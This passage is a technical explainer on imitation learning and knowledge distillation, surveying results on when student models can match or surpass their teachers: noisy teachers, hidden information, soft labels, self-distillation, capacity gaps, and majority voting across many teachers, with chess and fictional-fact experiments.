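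One experiment tested practical versions of NAIL on sums of 31 numbers modulo 7, with the working written out. The teacher had a 20% chance of going wrong at each token, and after its first error it produced only noise. The NAIL students still reached perfect accuracy, far above their teacher's. Cloning failed completely, as did ordinary on-policy distillation, even when the latter used more than a million queries. Training a student on its own outputs is therefore not always enough. The main difference is that NAIL always continues with the student's most probable token, while ordinary on-policy distillation samples at random. With a noise-free teacher, cloning learned fastest.

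One experiment used GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a teacher sampled at temperature 4 to make it noisy. This teacher scored 0%, and only the version of NAIL that used reverse KL divergence learned anything useful from it. The test goes beyond the theorems because the student had about a quarter of the teacher's parameters and may not have been able to represent the teacher.

The results fit together once it is clear what each student learns from and which teacher it has to match:

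| Result | What the student learns from | Teacher it must match | Main assumptions | Effect of task length T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell, cloning | Teacher's runs | The same teacher | Error rate ε in the teacher's runs | Extra cost up to T²ε |
| Ross and colleagues, DAgger | Teacher's answers on the student's runs | The same teacher | Error rate ε in the student's runs; one mistake costs at most u | Extra cost up to uTε |
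| Foster and colleagues, cloning | Teacher's runs | The same teacher | Student can represent the teacher; one shared rule; fixed limit on total reward | None |
| Sriraman and colleagues, cloning | Noisy teacher's runs | The clean teacher | Student can represent the clean teacher; known noise | Exponential in the worst case |
| Sriraman and colleagues, on-policy | Noisy teacher's answers on the student's runs | The clean teacher | Student can represent the clean teacher; known noise | At most polynomial |

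Cloning a noisy teacher still works well if the aim is only to match that teacher, including its mistakes. But recovering the teacher's error-free behavior from the same recordings is exponentially hard.

### When the teacher sees more than the student

A student can also fall below its teacher when it does not see everything the teacher sees. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives a simple example in which a student learns to follow another car by watching drone footage of human drivers. The car ahead slows down half the time. The human driver sees its tail light and accelerates only when the car ahead is not slowing, which always earns the full reward, α. The drone does not record the tail light, so the student can learn only that drivers accelerate half the time. It therefore accelerates at random with probability 0.5, does the right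 thing in half of all cases, and earns 0.5α.

The underlying rule is easy to state, but the student lacks the input it depends on. More footage would not help, because the student already accelerates exactly as often as the driver does. Training on rewards would not help either, because always accelerating and never accelerating both earn 0.5α.

Hidden information does not always make the clone perform worse than the teacher. In a companion example, random operating errors make the driver accelerate only 90% of the time, and nothing hidden affects the result directly. The clone also accelerates 90% of the time, and both earn 0.9α. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that cloning can match the teacher if two conditions hold: no hidden factor influences both the action and its result, and the student sees every recorded variable that directly influences the teacher's actions. Even when the first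 condition fails, a later action can sometimes make an earlier error irrelevant.

### The imitation gap in simulated tasks

Engineers often give a teacher extra information on purpose. In simulation, a teacher that can see the whole map learns quickly by trial and error, and a student with only a camera then copies it. The student sees less than the teacher, and researchers call the resulting loss of performance the *imitation gap*. Weihs and others earlier tried to reduce it by training the student with both the teacher's guidance and rewards. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) instead changes the teacher, so that it learns only behaviour the student can copy.

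One of the four tasks, Corners, shows why copying can fail so badly. The student starts in the centre of a 9-by-9 grid and has 60 steps to reach a target in one of the four corners. The teacher knows which corner and goes straight there. The student does not know, but it could visit all four in at most 28 steps. The teacher never demonstrates this because it never needs to. DAgger does not solve the problem, since the teacher's answers still depend on a target that the student cannot see.

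In TunnelVision, the teacher sees all the cells around it, while the student sees only the three in front and has to turn to look for obstacles. CollectHealth and QuarterCheetah have more complex observations, and in QuarterCheetah the student's images are partly masked. The table gives the students' success rates, except for QuarterCheetah, where it gives total reward.

| Student's training | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah |
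|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.28 | −268 |
| DAgger | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.84 | −484 |
| COSIL (teacher's guidance plus rewards) | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.08 | −308 |
| SITT (penalises the teacher for actions that are hard to copy) | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 721 |
| RAIL | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 2,510 |
| Rewards only, no teacher | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1,824 |

The teacher that the first three methods copied had a success rate of 1.00 on the first three tasks and scored 2,187 on QuarterCheetah. In Corners, the clone did about as well as a player who picks one corner at random. Students trained on rewards alone beat clones on every task, and COSIL's students did much worse than they would have without the teacher's guidance. Mammadov and colleagues repeated the experiments with students that had the missing information. All the older methods then matched or came close to the teacher,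 so the missing information was the main cause of their failures.

RAIL trains two encoders, networks that turn the teacher's and student's observations into lists of numbers. Training pushes the two lists to match whenever the observations come from the same moment, so they keep mainly what both can see. The teacher then learns a policy from rewards using only these numbers, and the student uses the same policy with its own encoder. The rewards must not affect the encoders. When Mammadov and colleagues let them, private information leaked into the teacher's policy and the student's success rate in Corners fell to 0.28. With the normal method, a separate network predicted the target corner from the teacher's numbers correctly 25.4% of the time, against 25% by chance.

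RAIL is of little use when the teacher is a human or a finished model, because it has to train the teacher itself. It also requires paired observations from the same moments.

A teacher's extra information is not always so harmful. In Ross and colleagues' Mario experiments, the teacher could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly, yet DAgger still produced a much better player than cloning did.

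### Causal confusion and other puzzles in robot cloning

Giving the student more information can also make the copy worse. Suppose a driver switches between accelerating and braking once every 50 steps, and the student can see the driver's previous action. Repeating that action matches the driver 98% of the time, but a car controlled this way that started out accelerating would never brake. In 2019, De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine described this kind of mistake as *causal confusion*, in which the student relies on something that accompanies the right action but does not cause it.

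Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, reproduced this and other puzzling results in simulated robot tasks. Their scripted demonstrators move smoothly, vary their strategies and occasionally make mistakes, as people do. The scripts can also generate unlimited new demonstrations, so the experiments can rule out a shortage of data as the cause of a failure. Most experiments used only two random seeds, so small differences between their results are uncertain.

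Students that could see recent history predicted the demonstrator's actions better than students that saw only the present, but did worse at the task. This happened even with unlimited data, so overfitting was not the cause. Causal confusion is one possible explanation. Another is that a longer input can differ from the training data in more ways. Park and Levine did not determine which is right.

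They also found that a student choosing a new action at every step almost always failed, while one that committed to 25 actions at a time, or half a second of movement, did well. One explanation is that errors accumulate, since choosing more often gives more chances to go wrong. But this cannot fully explain the result, because a student that chose a new action at every step using observations up to nine steps old also did well.

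Another explanation is that the demonstrator follows a plan that a single observation does not reveal. When Park and Levine made the demonstrator choose a new plan at every step, the difference between the two students shrank but did not disappear, so both explanations may be partly right. The hidden plan would also explain why unlimited demonstrations did not help, because a student that sees only the current observation cannot represent a demonstrator with a plan. This violates the main assumption behind Foster and colleagues' result.

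Other common explanations fit the results less well. On one task, students trained on 50,000 demonstrations did slightly worse than students trained on 10,000. Both sets came from the same source, so the drop was not due to the extra data being different in kind, as earlier researchers had suspected when they saw this effect. The network was not too small either, since the drop persisted in models four times as large. Park and Levine suggest that overfitting may help by keeping the student close to a particular demonstration, but their evidence for this is only indirect. Larger networks generally did better, and performance was still rising at about 500 million parameters. The usual training method, flow matching, does not fully explain this improvement, because students trained another way also improved with size.

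Park and Levine rescaled some of the numbers that described the robot and its surroundings, which left the information unchanged. Students trained with different scalings had almost identical errors on the demonstrations, but their success rates differed substantially. The demonstrator scripts could also compute the right action in any situation a student reached by itself, and errors measured in those situations predicted success better than errors on the demonstrator's own runs.

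## What a teacher's probabilities add to its answers

The clones in the driving and robot experiments received only the actions their teachers took. When the teacher is a model, it usually computes a probability for every possible answer, and the student can train on the full list of probabilities, called a *soft label*. An ordinary label names one answer. Soft labels often bring a student closer to its teacher, and some students trained on them have beaten teachers of the same size.

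How much a soft label adds to an answer depends on whether the teacher's errors are random or consistent. If the faulty adder errs at random, its soft label for 100 + 50 gives the right sum, 37, a probability of 0.9 and every other answer less than 0.001. One such label is enough to identify the right sum, whereas a single sampled answer is wrong one time in ten. But if the adder always gets this question wrong in the same way, its soft label puts all the probability on the wrong sum, and the student learns nothing more than it would from the answer alone.

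### Mistakes that are nearly right

Hinton and colleagues argued that much of the value of a teacher's probabilities lies in those it gives to wrong answers. A good image classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. The label "BMW" treats the two mistakes as equally bad, while a soft label, which gives the teacher's probability for every class, also shows which classes the teacher treats as similar.

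A confident teacher may give a wrong answer a probability of one in a million, which hardly affects the student's loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore raised the temperature T in the formula that turns a network's raw scores z into probabilities:

p(j) = exp(z_j / T) / Σ exp(z_i / T)

If a teacher's probabilities are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 at a temperature of T = 1, the same scores give about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07 at T = 2. The student trains at the higher temperature and uses T = 1 afterwards.

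In a test on handwritten digits, a small network trained only on ordinary labels made 146 errors on 10,000 images. When the small network was also trained to match the soft labels of a larger network, it made 74 errors, close to the larger network's 67. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of soft labels, because the network trained only on ordinary labels had no *regularisation*, meaning any technique that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely.

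Another experiment gives better evidence that the teacher's probabilities for wrong answers carry information. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images, and it still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of its errors occurred because it scored "3" too low on all images. When they raised that score by an amount chosen using the test set, the student recognised 98.6% of the threes. It could have learned about threes only from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits.

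### Less noise than a single label

Menon, Rawat and colleagues gave a different explanation in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (2021). Many inputs have no certain answer, so an ordinary label is one random draw from the possible answers. The ideal soft label would give the true probability of each answer. Statisticians call these the Bayes class probabilities.

Suppose 70% of blurry photographs of a certain kind show dogs, 25% show wolves and 5% show foxes. A student currently gives these animals probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With cross-entropy loss, each training example pushes the student's raw score for an animal in proportion to the label's probability for that animal minus the student's probability.

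| Label | How often it occurs | Push on "dog" | Push on "wolf" | Push on "fox" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 70% | +0.40 | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| Wolf | 25% | −0.60 | +0.70 | −0.10 |
| Fox | 5% | −0.60 | −0.30 | +0.90 |
| Average of the single labels | | +0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Soft label (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) | Always | +0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Single labels move the student in the right direction on average, but any one of them may move it far in the wrong direction. The soft label produces the average update every time. The student's loss likewise varies with single labels, coming to 0.51, 1.20 or 2.30 depending on which label comes up, while the soft label always gives the average, 0.77.

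Menon and colleagues proved that for any fixed student, the average loss on a training set varies less with ideal soft labels than with single labels, unless the answer is certain or the student's loss is the same for every possible answer. In their simulation, the benefit was largest when the student had few examples, because the noise in single labels averages out over many examples.

Real teachers only estimate the odds. For a student trained on N examples, Menon and colleagues bounded the expected squared difference between the loss it minimises and its true expected loss:

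E[(distilled loss − true loss)²] ≤ V/N + O((E‖p_t − p*‖)²)

In the bound, V is the variance of the student's loss under the teacher's soft labels, N is the number of training examples, p_t is the teacher's probabilities, and p* is the true probabilities. More examples shrink only the V/N term, so errors in the teacher's probabilities can still cause errors in a student trained on plenty of data. Because this is an upper bound, it does not prove that a poor teacher must harm the student.

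The quality of a teacher's probabilities helps to explain why the most accurate teacher is not always the best one. Menon and colleagues trained image classifiers from 8 to 56 layers deep and distilled each into an 8-layer student. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but beyond 14 layers their probabilities got worse, and the 14-layer teacher produced the best student. In a simulation, they distorted a teacher's probabilities without changing its accuracy, and its students became less accurate. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) likewise reports that teachers whose probabilities are closer to the true ones give steadier training and more accurate students. It recommends Bayesian networks as teachers because their probabilities tend to be more reliable.

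### Students that beat a teacher of their own size

Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers and then distilled each one into a new, randomly initialized network of the same design, a method called *self-distillation*. On the CIFAR-100 photographs, students trained without the true labels outperformed their teachers for all four DenseNets (a type of image network).

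Furlanello and colleagues also ran two controls. In one, they shuffled the teacher's probabilities among the wrong answers, so the probabilities no longer showed which wrong answers resembled the right one. In the other, the student trained on the true labels and used the teacher's confidence only to weight each example. The table gives the percentage of test images each network misclassified.

| Network size (parameters) | Teacher | Student with soft labels | Student with shuffled soft labels | Student with true labels weighted by confidence |
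|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 million | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.84 | 17.84 |
| 16.1 million | 17.69 | 16.69 | 17.43 | 17.42 |
| 22.4 million | 17.16 | 16.36 | 16.84 | 17.16 |
| 50.4 million | 16.87 | 16.00 | 16.34 | 17.12 |

Students trained on shuffled labels still beat their teachers, so similarity between classes cannot be the whole explanation. It does seem to matter, though, because every network did better with unshuffled labels.

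The gains were less reliable elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, five of eight students beat their teachers and three did slightly worse. Two language models also improved, but only when the students trained on the real text as well as the teacher's probabilities. One model's perplexity fell from 71.87 to 68.56 (lower perplexity means better text prediction). Repeating the process on CIFAR-100, with each student teaching the next, gave uneven gains that levelled off after a few generations.

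A student can outperform a teacher that is its only source of information. Furlanello and colleagues note that their teachers generally reached 100% accuracy on the CIFAR training images. The teachers made their errors on new images, so their top answers on the training images gave the student almost no mistakes to copy. In effect, the student received the right answers plus information the teacher was never given about the alternatives. Premise 5 of the ceiling argument fails here because the teacher is far more reliable on the student's training inputs than on its test inputs.

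An experiment by Stanton and colleagues fits this explanation. They distilled some students on their teachers' training images and others on images the teachers had not been trained on. The first group matched their teachers less closely but was more accurate.

### Why repeated self-distillation eventually hurts

A student can also improve because training favours simple functions, whatever the teacher's outputs. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, analysed this for a model that fits a curve to noisy points. The model looks for the smoothest curve whose average squared error stays within a set tolerance. Its solution is a weighted sum of patterns, some smooth and some wiggly. Each round of training multiplies the weight of pattern k by

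d_k / (d_k + c)

where d_k is larger for smoother patterns and c is a positive number that depends on the tolerance and the current targets. Suppose c stays at 0.1, a smooth pattern has d = 1 and a wiggly one has d = 0.1. One round keeps 91% of the smooth pattern and 50% of the wiggly one. After four rounds, 68% of the smooth pattern remains but only 6% of the wiggly one.

If the wiggly patterns are mostly noise, the first rounds improve the curve. Later rounds remove real detail too. Each round also shrinks the targets for the next, so a flat line at zero eventually falls within the tolerance and the model learns nothing more. In an example with 11 noisy points from a sine wave, this happened after three rounds of self-distillation. Allowing a larger error from the start does not have the same effect, because it does not progressively remove the wiggly patterns.

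Mobahi and colleagues proved their results for this kind of curve fitting, which resembles the training of very wide neural networks. They also ran more than ten rounds of self-distillation on ordinary image classifiers. Accuracy on the original training labels fell, while test accuracy first rose and then fell, as the theory predicts. The student improves because a preference for smooth functions also shapes what it learns, which makes premise 4 of the ceiling argument false. But this preference contains no new information about the task, so applying it repeatedly cannot help indefinitely.

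### When closer matching makes a student worse

Self-distillation helps only when the student copies the teacher imperfectly, which is common. Besides the CIFAR-100 networks described earlier, Stanton and colleagues found low fidelity with another type of image network, with the larger ImageNet collection and with film reviews. Making the student larger hardly improved fidelity.

A student did closely match its teacher in one easy case. The teacher was a small digit classifier, trained on just 200 images and about 85% accurate. It was distilled into a network of the same design using up to several hundred thousand images. The student agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test images and was no more accurate. In harder tests with a group of five networks as the teacher, the ways of altering the training images that made the student most accurate were not those that made it match the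 teacher most closely.

Yuan and Tao (2026), in *Learning Beyond Full Imitation*, proved exactly when closer imitation must undo progress on the task. Their theorem covers a single example with a known right answer y. The student gives answer j probability p_j, and the teacher gives it t_j. The student's *margin* over a wrong answer j is log(p_y / p_j), which grows as y becomes more probable relative to j. Every change that brings the student closer to the teacher, measured by forward KL divergence, reduces at least one margin if and only if p_j ≤ t_j for every wrong answer j.

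The proof rests on an identity. If the student moves from p to a new prediction p′, and ΔM_j is the change in its margin over answer j, then

KL(t ‖ p′) − KL(t ‖ p) = KL(p ‖ p′) + Σ (t_j − p_j) ΔM_j

where the sum runs over the wrong answers. If no t_j − p_j is negative and no margin shrinks, every term on the right is zero or positive, so any change moves the student further from the teacher.

In Yuan and Tao's example, the student assigns probability 0.90 to the right answer and 0.07 and 0.03 to the two wrong ones, while the teacher assigns 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35. Moving towards the teacher would make the student less sure of the right answer, but the student can still learn that the second wrong answer is more plausible than the first. It can adopt the teacher's 5-to-7 ratio between them without losing margin over either wrong answer if it raises the right answer's probability to at least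 35/37. At that minimum, its probabilities are about 0.946, 0.023 and 0.032. The student then matches the teacher's relative probabilities for the wrong answers, yet its KL divergence from the teacher has risen from 0.85 to 1.10.

Yuan and Tao built a training method on this result. It reached 88.05% accuracy on CIFAR-100, 0.47 percentage points above standard distillation, and gained 0.35 points on a text-classification task. The theorem may explain little of these gains, since the method did about equally well without the step that protects the margins.

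### The capacity gap

A student may also be unable to use all the information in a strong teacher's outputs. Researchers have found that, beyond some point, improving the teacher makes the student worse, which they call the *capacity gap*.

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge and colleagues measured this with language models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. As the teachers improved, the students matched them less and less closely, and eventually this outweighed the benefit of a better teacher. Busbridge and colleagues fitted the student's cross-entropy on real text, L_S, with the formula

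L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_T is the teacher's cross-entropy, and L₀ is the cross-entropy the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same amount of text. N is the number of parameters in the student, D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it trains on, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The formula predicted the results to within about 1%.

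Everything after L_T measures how badly the student copies its teacher. This part shrinks when the student is larger or trains for longer. A better teacher lowers L_T but increases this part, so the student does best with a teacher of intermediate quality. The balance depends on the ratio of L_T to L₀, which compares how well the teacher and student learn, so the gap between them is not only a matter of size.

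Under the formula, even an unlimited student can only approach the teacher's loss, because the second term is always positive. The formula therefore cannot reproduce the experiments in which some students beat their teachers.

Busbridge and colleagues used the law to work out when distillation is a better use of computing power than ordinary training. Ordinary training always catches up given enough text and computation, so the student's training must stay below a certain amount of either, which is higher for larger students. The teacher must also already exist or have other uses, because training a teacher just to produce one student takes more computation than it saves.

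The capacity gap may matter less when a student learns from a teacher's written reasoning, without seeing its probabilities. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, repeated earlier mathematics experiments that had found a gap. They also compared students' scores before and after distillation, which the earlier experiments had not done, and found that most students got worse whichever teacher they had. The earlier experiments had also used only problems that both teachers solved, which removed one of the stronger teacher's advantages.

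Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students, and used every correct solution from each teacher. With teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters, distillation reliably helped on 11 tasks. Of these, 8 showed signs of a capacity gap, meaning that the weaker teacher was better for the smallest students but its advantage faded or reversed for larger ones. When the teachers differed in the length of their reasoning, only 2 of 10 tasks showed this pattern. On tasks where one teacher was much better than the other, its students did at least as well as the other's, so a capacity gap does not necessarily make the weaker teacher the better choice.

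### Weak teachers in pretraining

If soft labels help partly by reducing noise, a teacher might be useful even when it is worse than its student. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, tested this in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. They trained 24 teachers of different sizes on different amounts of text. They then used each to help train a student of 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. The student minimised a mixture of two losses:

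(1 − α) × loss on the real next token + α × KL divergence from the teacher

The table shows the relative change in the student's average score on 15 benchmarks, compared with the same student trained without a teacher. Without a teacher, the student scored 40.1%, so a gain of 4.3% is about 1.7 percentage points.

| Teacher's training text (tokens) | 0.7 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 3.8 billion | 8 billion |
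|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | −0.5% | −0.4% | −0.8% | +0.9% |
| 30 billion | +1.3% | +1.4% | +2.6% | +4.3% |
| 50 billion | +0.7% | +1.5% | +3.4% | +3.2% |
| 80 billion | +0.9% | +1.8% | +3.6% | +3.9% |
| 100 billion | +0.7% | +1.9% | +3.3% | +3.2% |
| 300 billion | +1.5% | +4.3% | +3.5% | +2.8% |

A teacher with less than half the student's parameters, trained on three-fifths as much text, raised the student's benchmark score by 1.3%. But it made the student slightly worse at predicting text, both from the training source and from elsewhere. A teacher identical to the student except for its random seed improved all three measures. The largest teacher helped the student less on the benchmarks as the teacher trained beyond 30 billion tokens, even though its own performance kept improving.

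The smallest gains are uncertain because Lu and Liu tried six values of α for each teacher and reported the best one for each measure, which favours distillation. They found the same overall pattern when they chose one value for all measures. The comparison does not count the resources used to train the teacher.

Weak teachers worked best with a low α, usually 0.2, which kept most of the weight on the real text. Training on the teacher's probabilities alone was generally worse than training on the mixture. The real text can correct the teacher's mistakes, but a student fine-tuned only on a weaker model's labels has no such correction. The students trained on the mixture do not show that copying alone can beat a teacher, because their training violates premise 4.

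Lu and Liu's results partly agree with the scaling law. On new text from the training source, a teacher's loss largely predicted how much the teacher helped its student, whatever the teacher's size, as Busbridge and colleagues had found. On other kinds of text, small teachers trained for longer often helped more than larger teachers with a lower loss. Lu and Liu suggest that the small teachers' longer training had covered a wider range of text.

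## Averaging out errors and combining teachers' strengths

A model that learns from human writing or human games has thousands of teachers, who make different mistakes and know different things. Abreu and colleagues named three ways a student can use these differences to outperform all its teachers. In *denoising*, the student gives the teachers' most common answer, which drops premise 2 of the ceiling argument. In *selection*, it learns each subject mainly from the teachers who know it, which drops premise 3. In *generalisation*, it combines what different teachers know to answer questions that none of them could, which drops premise 5.

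### Low temperature as a majority vote

A student that perfectly copies several teachers gives each answer the average of the probabilities the teachers give it. If each teacher puts all its probability on one answer, this average is the share of teachers who chose that answer. A student that always picks its most probable answer therefore picks the one with the most votes from the teachers, even if that is not a majority.

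Lowering the sampling temperature moves the student gradually from sampling to voting. A temperature of T raises each answer's probability to the power 1/T, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. Suppose two teachers each give the right answer with probability 0.4, and each has its own wrong answer that it gives the rest of the time. A student that copies both equally gives the right answer with probability 0.4 and each wrong answer with probability 0.3. The right answer's probability rises to 0.47 at T = 0.5 and 0.90 at T = 0.1, so at the lower temperature the student is usually right even though each teacher is wrong 60% of the time.

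Zhang and colleagues proved when this works. Write f̂_max for the student that always gives its most probable answer. Their Proposition 2 states that the student beats its best teacher at every temperature below some level if and only if

R(f̂_max) > max R(f_i)

As the temperature approaches zero, the student's choices and expected reward approach those of f̂_max. Low temperature therefore helps the student outperform its best teacher only if the vote is better than that teacher.

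Proposition 3 covers a single teacher that answers at random with probability ρ and correctly otherwise. The right answer remains the most probable for any ρ below 1. If the faulty adder guessed among its 113 possible answers 99% of the time, it would give the right sum with probability 1.9% and each wrong sum with probability 0.9%. A perfect copy of this adder, sampled at near-zero temperature, would always be right. A real student would need a great deal of data to detect such a small difference, unless it learned the rule.

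Proposition 4 covers specialists who are perfect in their own fields and guess at random elsewhere, with a test that includes at least two of the fields. If 100 adders each know a different hundredth of the sums, their average again gives the right sum a probability of 1.9% and each wrong one 0.9%. Voting works here even though every specialist answers every kind of question equally often. But it depends on the others guessing at random, because if they shared a wrong belief, they would easily outvote the one specialist who knew the answer.

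### Independent and shared errors

If an adder always gets the same sums wrong, a model trained to copy it learns those wrong answers as the most probable ones, so lowering the temperature does not correct them. Training on several such adders can correct the errors if the adders get different sums wrong. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, five teachers each used a different distortion of the correct rule to sort random points into ten classes. The student trained on their outputs did better than the best teacher when the teachers differed widely and the temperature was low.

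The benefit of a majority vote depends on how much the teachers' errors overlap. Suppose each teacher is right on 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, three teachers are all right 0.6³ = 21.6% of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2% of the time, so the vote is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 teachers, it is right about 98% of the time. If all the teachers make the same errors, the vote stays at 60% however many there are.

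Real teachers usually fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose a fifth of the questions are trick questions. Each teacher answers trick questions correctly 20% of the time and ordinary questions 70% of the time, so each still scores 60% overall.

| Number of teachers | Independent errors | Some trick questions | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 64.8% | 60% |
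| 11 | 75% | 74% | 60% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% | 60% |

With three teachers, the trick questions don't affect the score. With 101, the vote gets nearly every ordinary question right and nearly every trick question wrong, so adding more teachers would not help.

A theorem in *Odds Law* (2026) generalises this example. As the number of voters grows, the vote fails only in situations where each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Shared influences that never push voters below even odds of being right only slow the vote's progress towards the right answer, though they can slow it a lot. If n votes have correlation γ, the result varies about as much as it would with n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) applies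 a similar model to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks, and likewise finds that shared errors leave a failure rate that extra voters cannot remove.

### Chess models trained on weak players

Zhang and colleagues tested denoising with ChessFormer, a 50-million-parameter model that predicts the next character in written records of human chess games. They trained separate versions on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 on the website Lichess. The training data included the moves and results but not the players' ratings, the rules or the board positions. The researchers rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of strength. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

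At a temperature of 0.001, the models with teachers rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They surpassed their teachers only at low temperatures. The model with teachers rated up to 1500 did not surpass that limit.

Most of the gain came from relatively few positions. In 100 games by the 1000 model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. The uneven gains fit the idea that weak players often play reasonably and then lose through a serious blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, no single blunder is likely to be the most common move.

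Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model failed because its teachers' moves were less varied. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player may not play like a 2000 player who does. In positions that many players had reached, moves varied most in the games limited to 1000 and least in those limited to 1500. This evidence is limited because most positions after move 16 were unique, with only one recorded move. All three models ended up near 1500, so the limit could instead come from the model, which had to work out the board from text. Imitation can produce stronger play. The base model in *CHSM8* (2026), whose training was not restricted to weak players, beat the 1500 model in 163 of 200 games and lost 7.

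Zhang and colleagues call the effect in chess "just denoising of errors" and state that they have no evidence of novel abstract reasoning. They also found that lower temperatures improved language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, though this does not show that the models surpassed the people who wrote their training text.

A larger chess model, Allie, gives a better idea of how much denoising helps at a high level. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained it on 91 million games by players of all levels, with the players' ratings as an input. They then had it imitate 2500-rated players against human opponents of about that rating. Allie performed at a rating of 2136 when it sampled its moves and 2260 when it always played the most probable one. Removing random errors gained about 120 points but left it 240 short of the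 players it was imitating. When Allie also searched ahead, it reached 2528. Strong players' moves seem to depend partly on calculation that the model could not reproduce without search, even when it always chose its most probable move.

### Learning each subject from those who know it

Abreu and colleagues studied all three modes with roughly 54,500 made-up facts about 25,000 fictional people, places and things. Simulated teachers wrote paragraphs stating these facts, and a language model trained on the paragraphs then had to complete each fact.

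In the denoising experiment, each teacher had a random share of the facts right and a false version of the rest. With 100 teachers that each had 20% right, the student completed over 80% of the facts correctly at temperature zero. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the teachers'. About 20 teachers would have had any given fact right, while the other 80 had separately generated errors, so the right answer could be the most common one even if only a fifth of the teachers gave it.

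People who do not know a subject often share the same misconceptions, however, and a vote may then choose the misconception. Selection can help if experts write more than others about their own subjects. For two teachers a and b, let r_a(x) again be teacher a's expected reward on question x and g_a(x) the probability that a supplies the answer. The student's lead over each teacher is

Lead over a: E_x [ g_b(x) (r_b(x) − r_a(x)) ]

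Lead over b: E_x [ g_a(x) (r_a(x) − r_b(x)) ]

The student beats both teachers exactly when its lead over each is positive. Requiring the sum of the two leads to be positive gives the earlier condition from Abreu and colleagues, that the teacher who is better at a question must also tend to be the one who answers it. Meeting this condition is not enough, because the sum can be positive even when one lead is negative. In the example of the lawyer and the cryptographer, the student's 12-point lead over the lawyer is the average of an 8-point loss on law and a 32-point gain on cryptography.

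To test selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 subjects and gave each teacher more knowledge of some subjects than others. Teachers included a fact in their writing with probability

αs + (1 − α)

where s is the teacher's accuracy on the subject, and α controls how closely teachers keep to what they know. At α = 1, a teacher with 90% accuracy on one subject and 5% on another includes 90% of the possible facts about the first but only 5% about the second. At α = 0.8, these figures become 92% and 24%, so the teacher writes much more about the unfamiliar subject. The student's accuracy rose with α. With enough teachers it was nearly perfect, even when each teacher knew only 1% of the facts. Voting may have contributed to this result, because the teachers' false beliefs appear to have been generated separately.

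A student can also learn to distinguish its teachers if the training data identify them. Maia-2, a chess model, takes a player's rating as input and predicts that player's move, including any mistakes. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied positions where Maia-2 blunders when imitating weak players but finds the best move when imitating strong ones. Simple classifiers could detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the model's internal state with about 96% accuracy, whichever rating it was imitating. Retraining only the final layer, which turns the internal state into a move, raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 82.8%.

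So Maia-2 seems to keep much of its chess knowledge when it plays badly. This fits the idea that a model of many people can have shared knowledge that it uses differently for each person. The result does not show that Maia-2 could surpass its strongest teachers, because Jiao and colleagues used the best moves as training targets and chose positions where the model already found those moves at its highest rating.

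### Questions that no teacher could answer

Suppose one teacher has learned that the fictional Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another has learned who governs Galadron Abyss. Neither can answer the question "Who governs the place where Glimmerhold died?" This is a *two-hop* question because answering it requires two facts in succession.

Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on single facts from many teachers. They also trained it on 80,000 two-hop examples, each combining two facts from the same teacher. The test questions required facts from two different teachers.

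| Method | Accuracy on two-hop questions across teachers |
|---|---|
| Simple guessing rule | 20% |
| Standard training | 34% |
| Single facts also reworded in training | 37% |
| Student writes out the intermediate step | Over 60% |

The student knew nearly all the individual facts, so its main difficulty was combining them. Writing "Galadron Abyss" before the final answer splits the problem into two questions, each of which at least one teacher could answer. Abreu and colleagues point out that this reduces generalisation to selecting among the teachers' answers.

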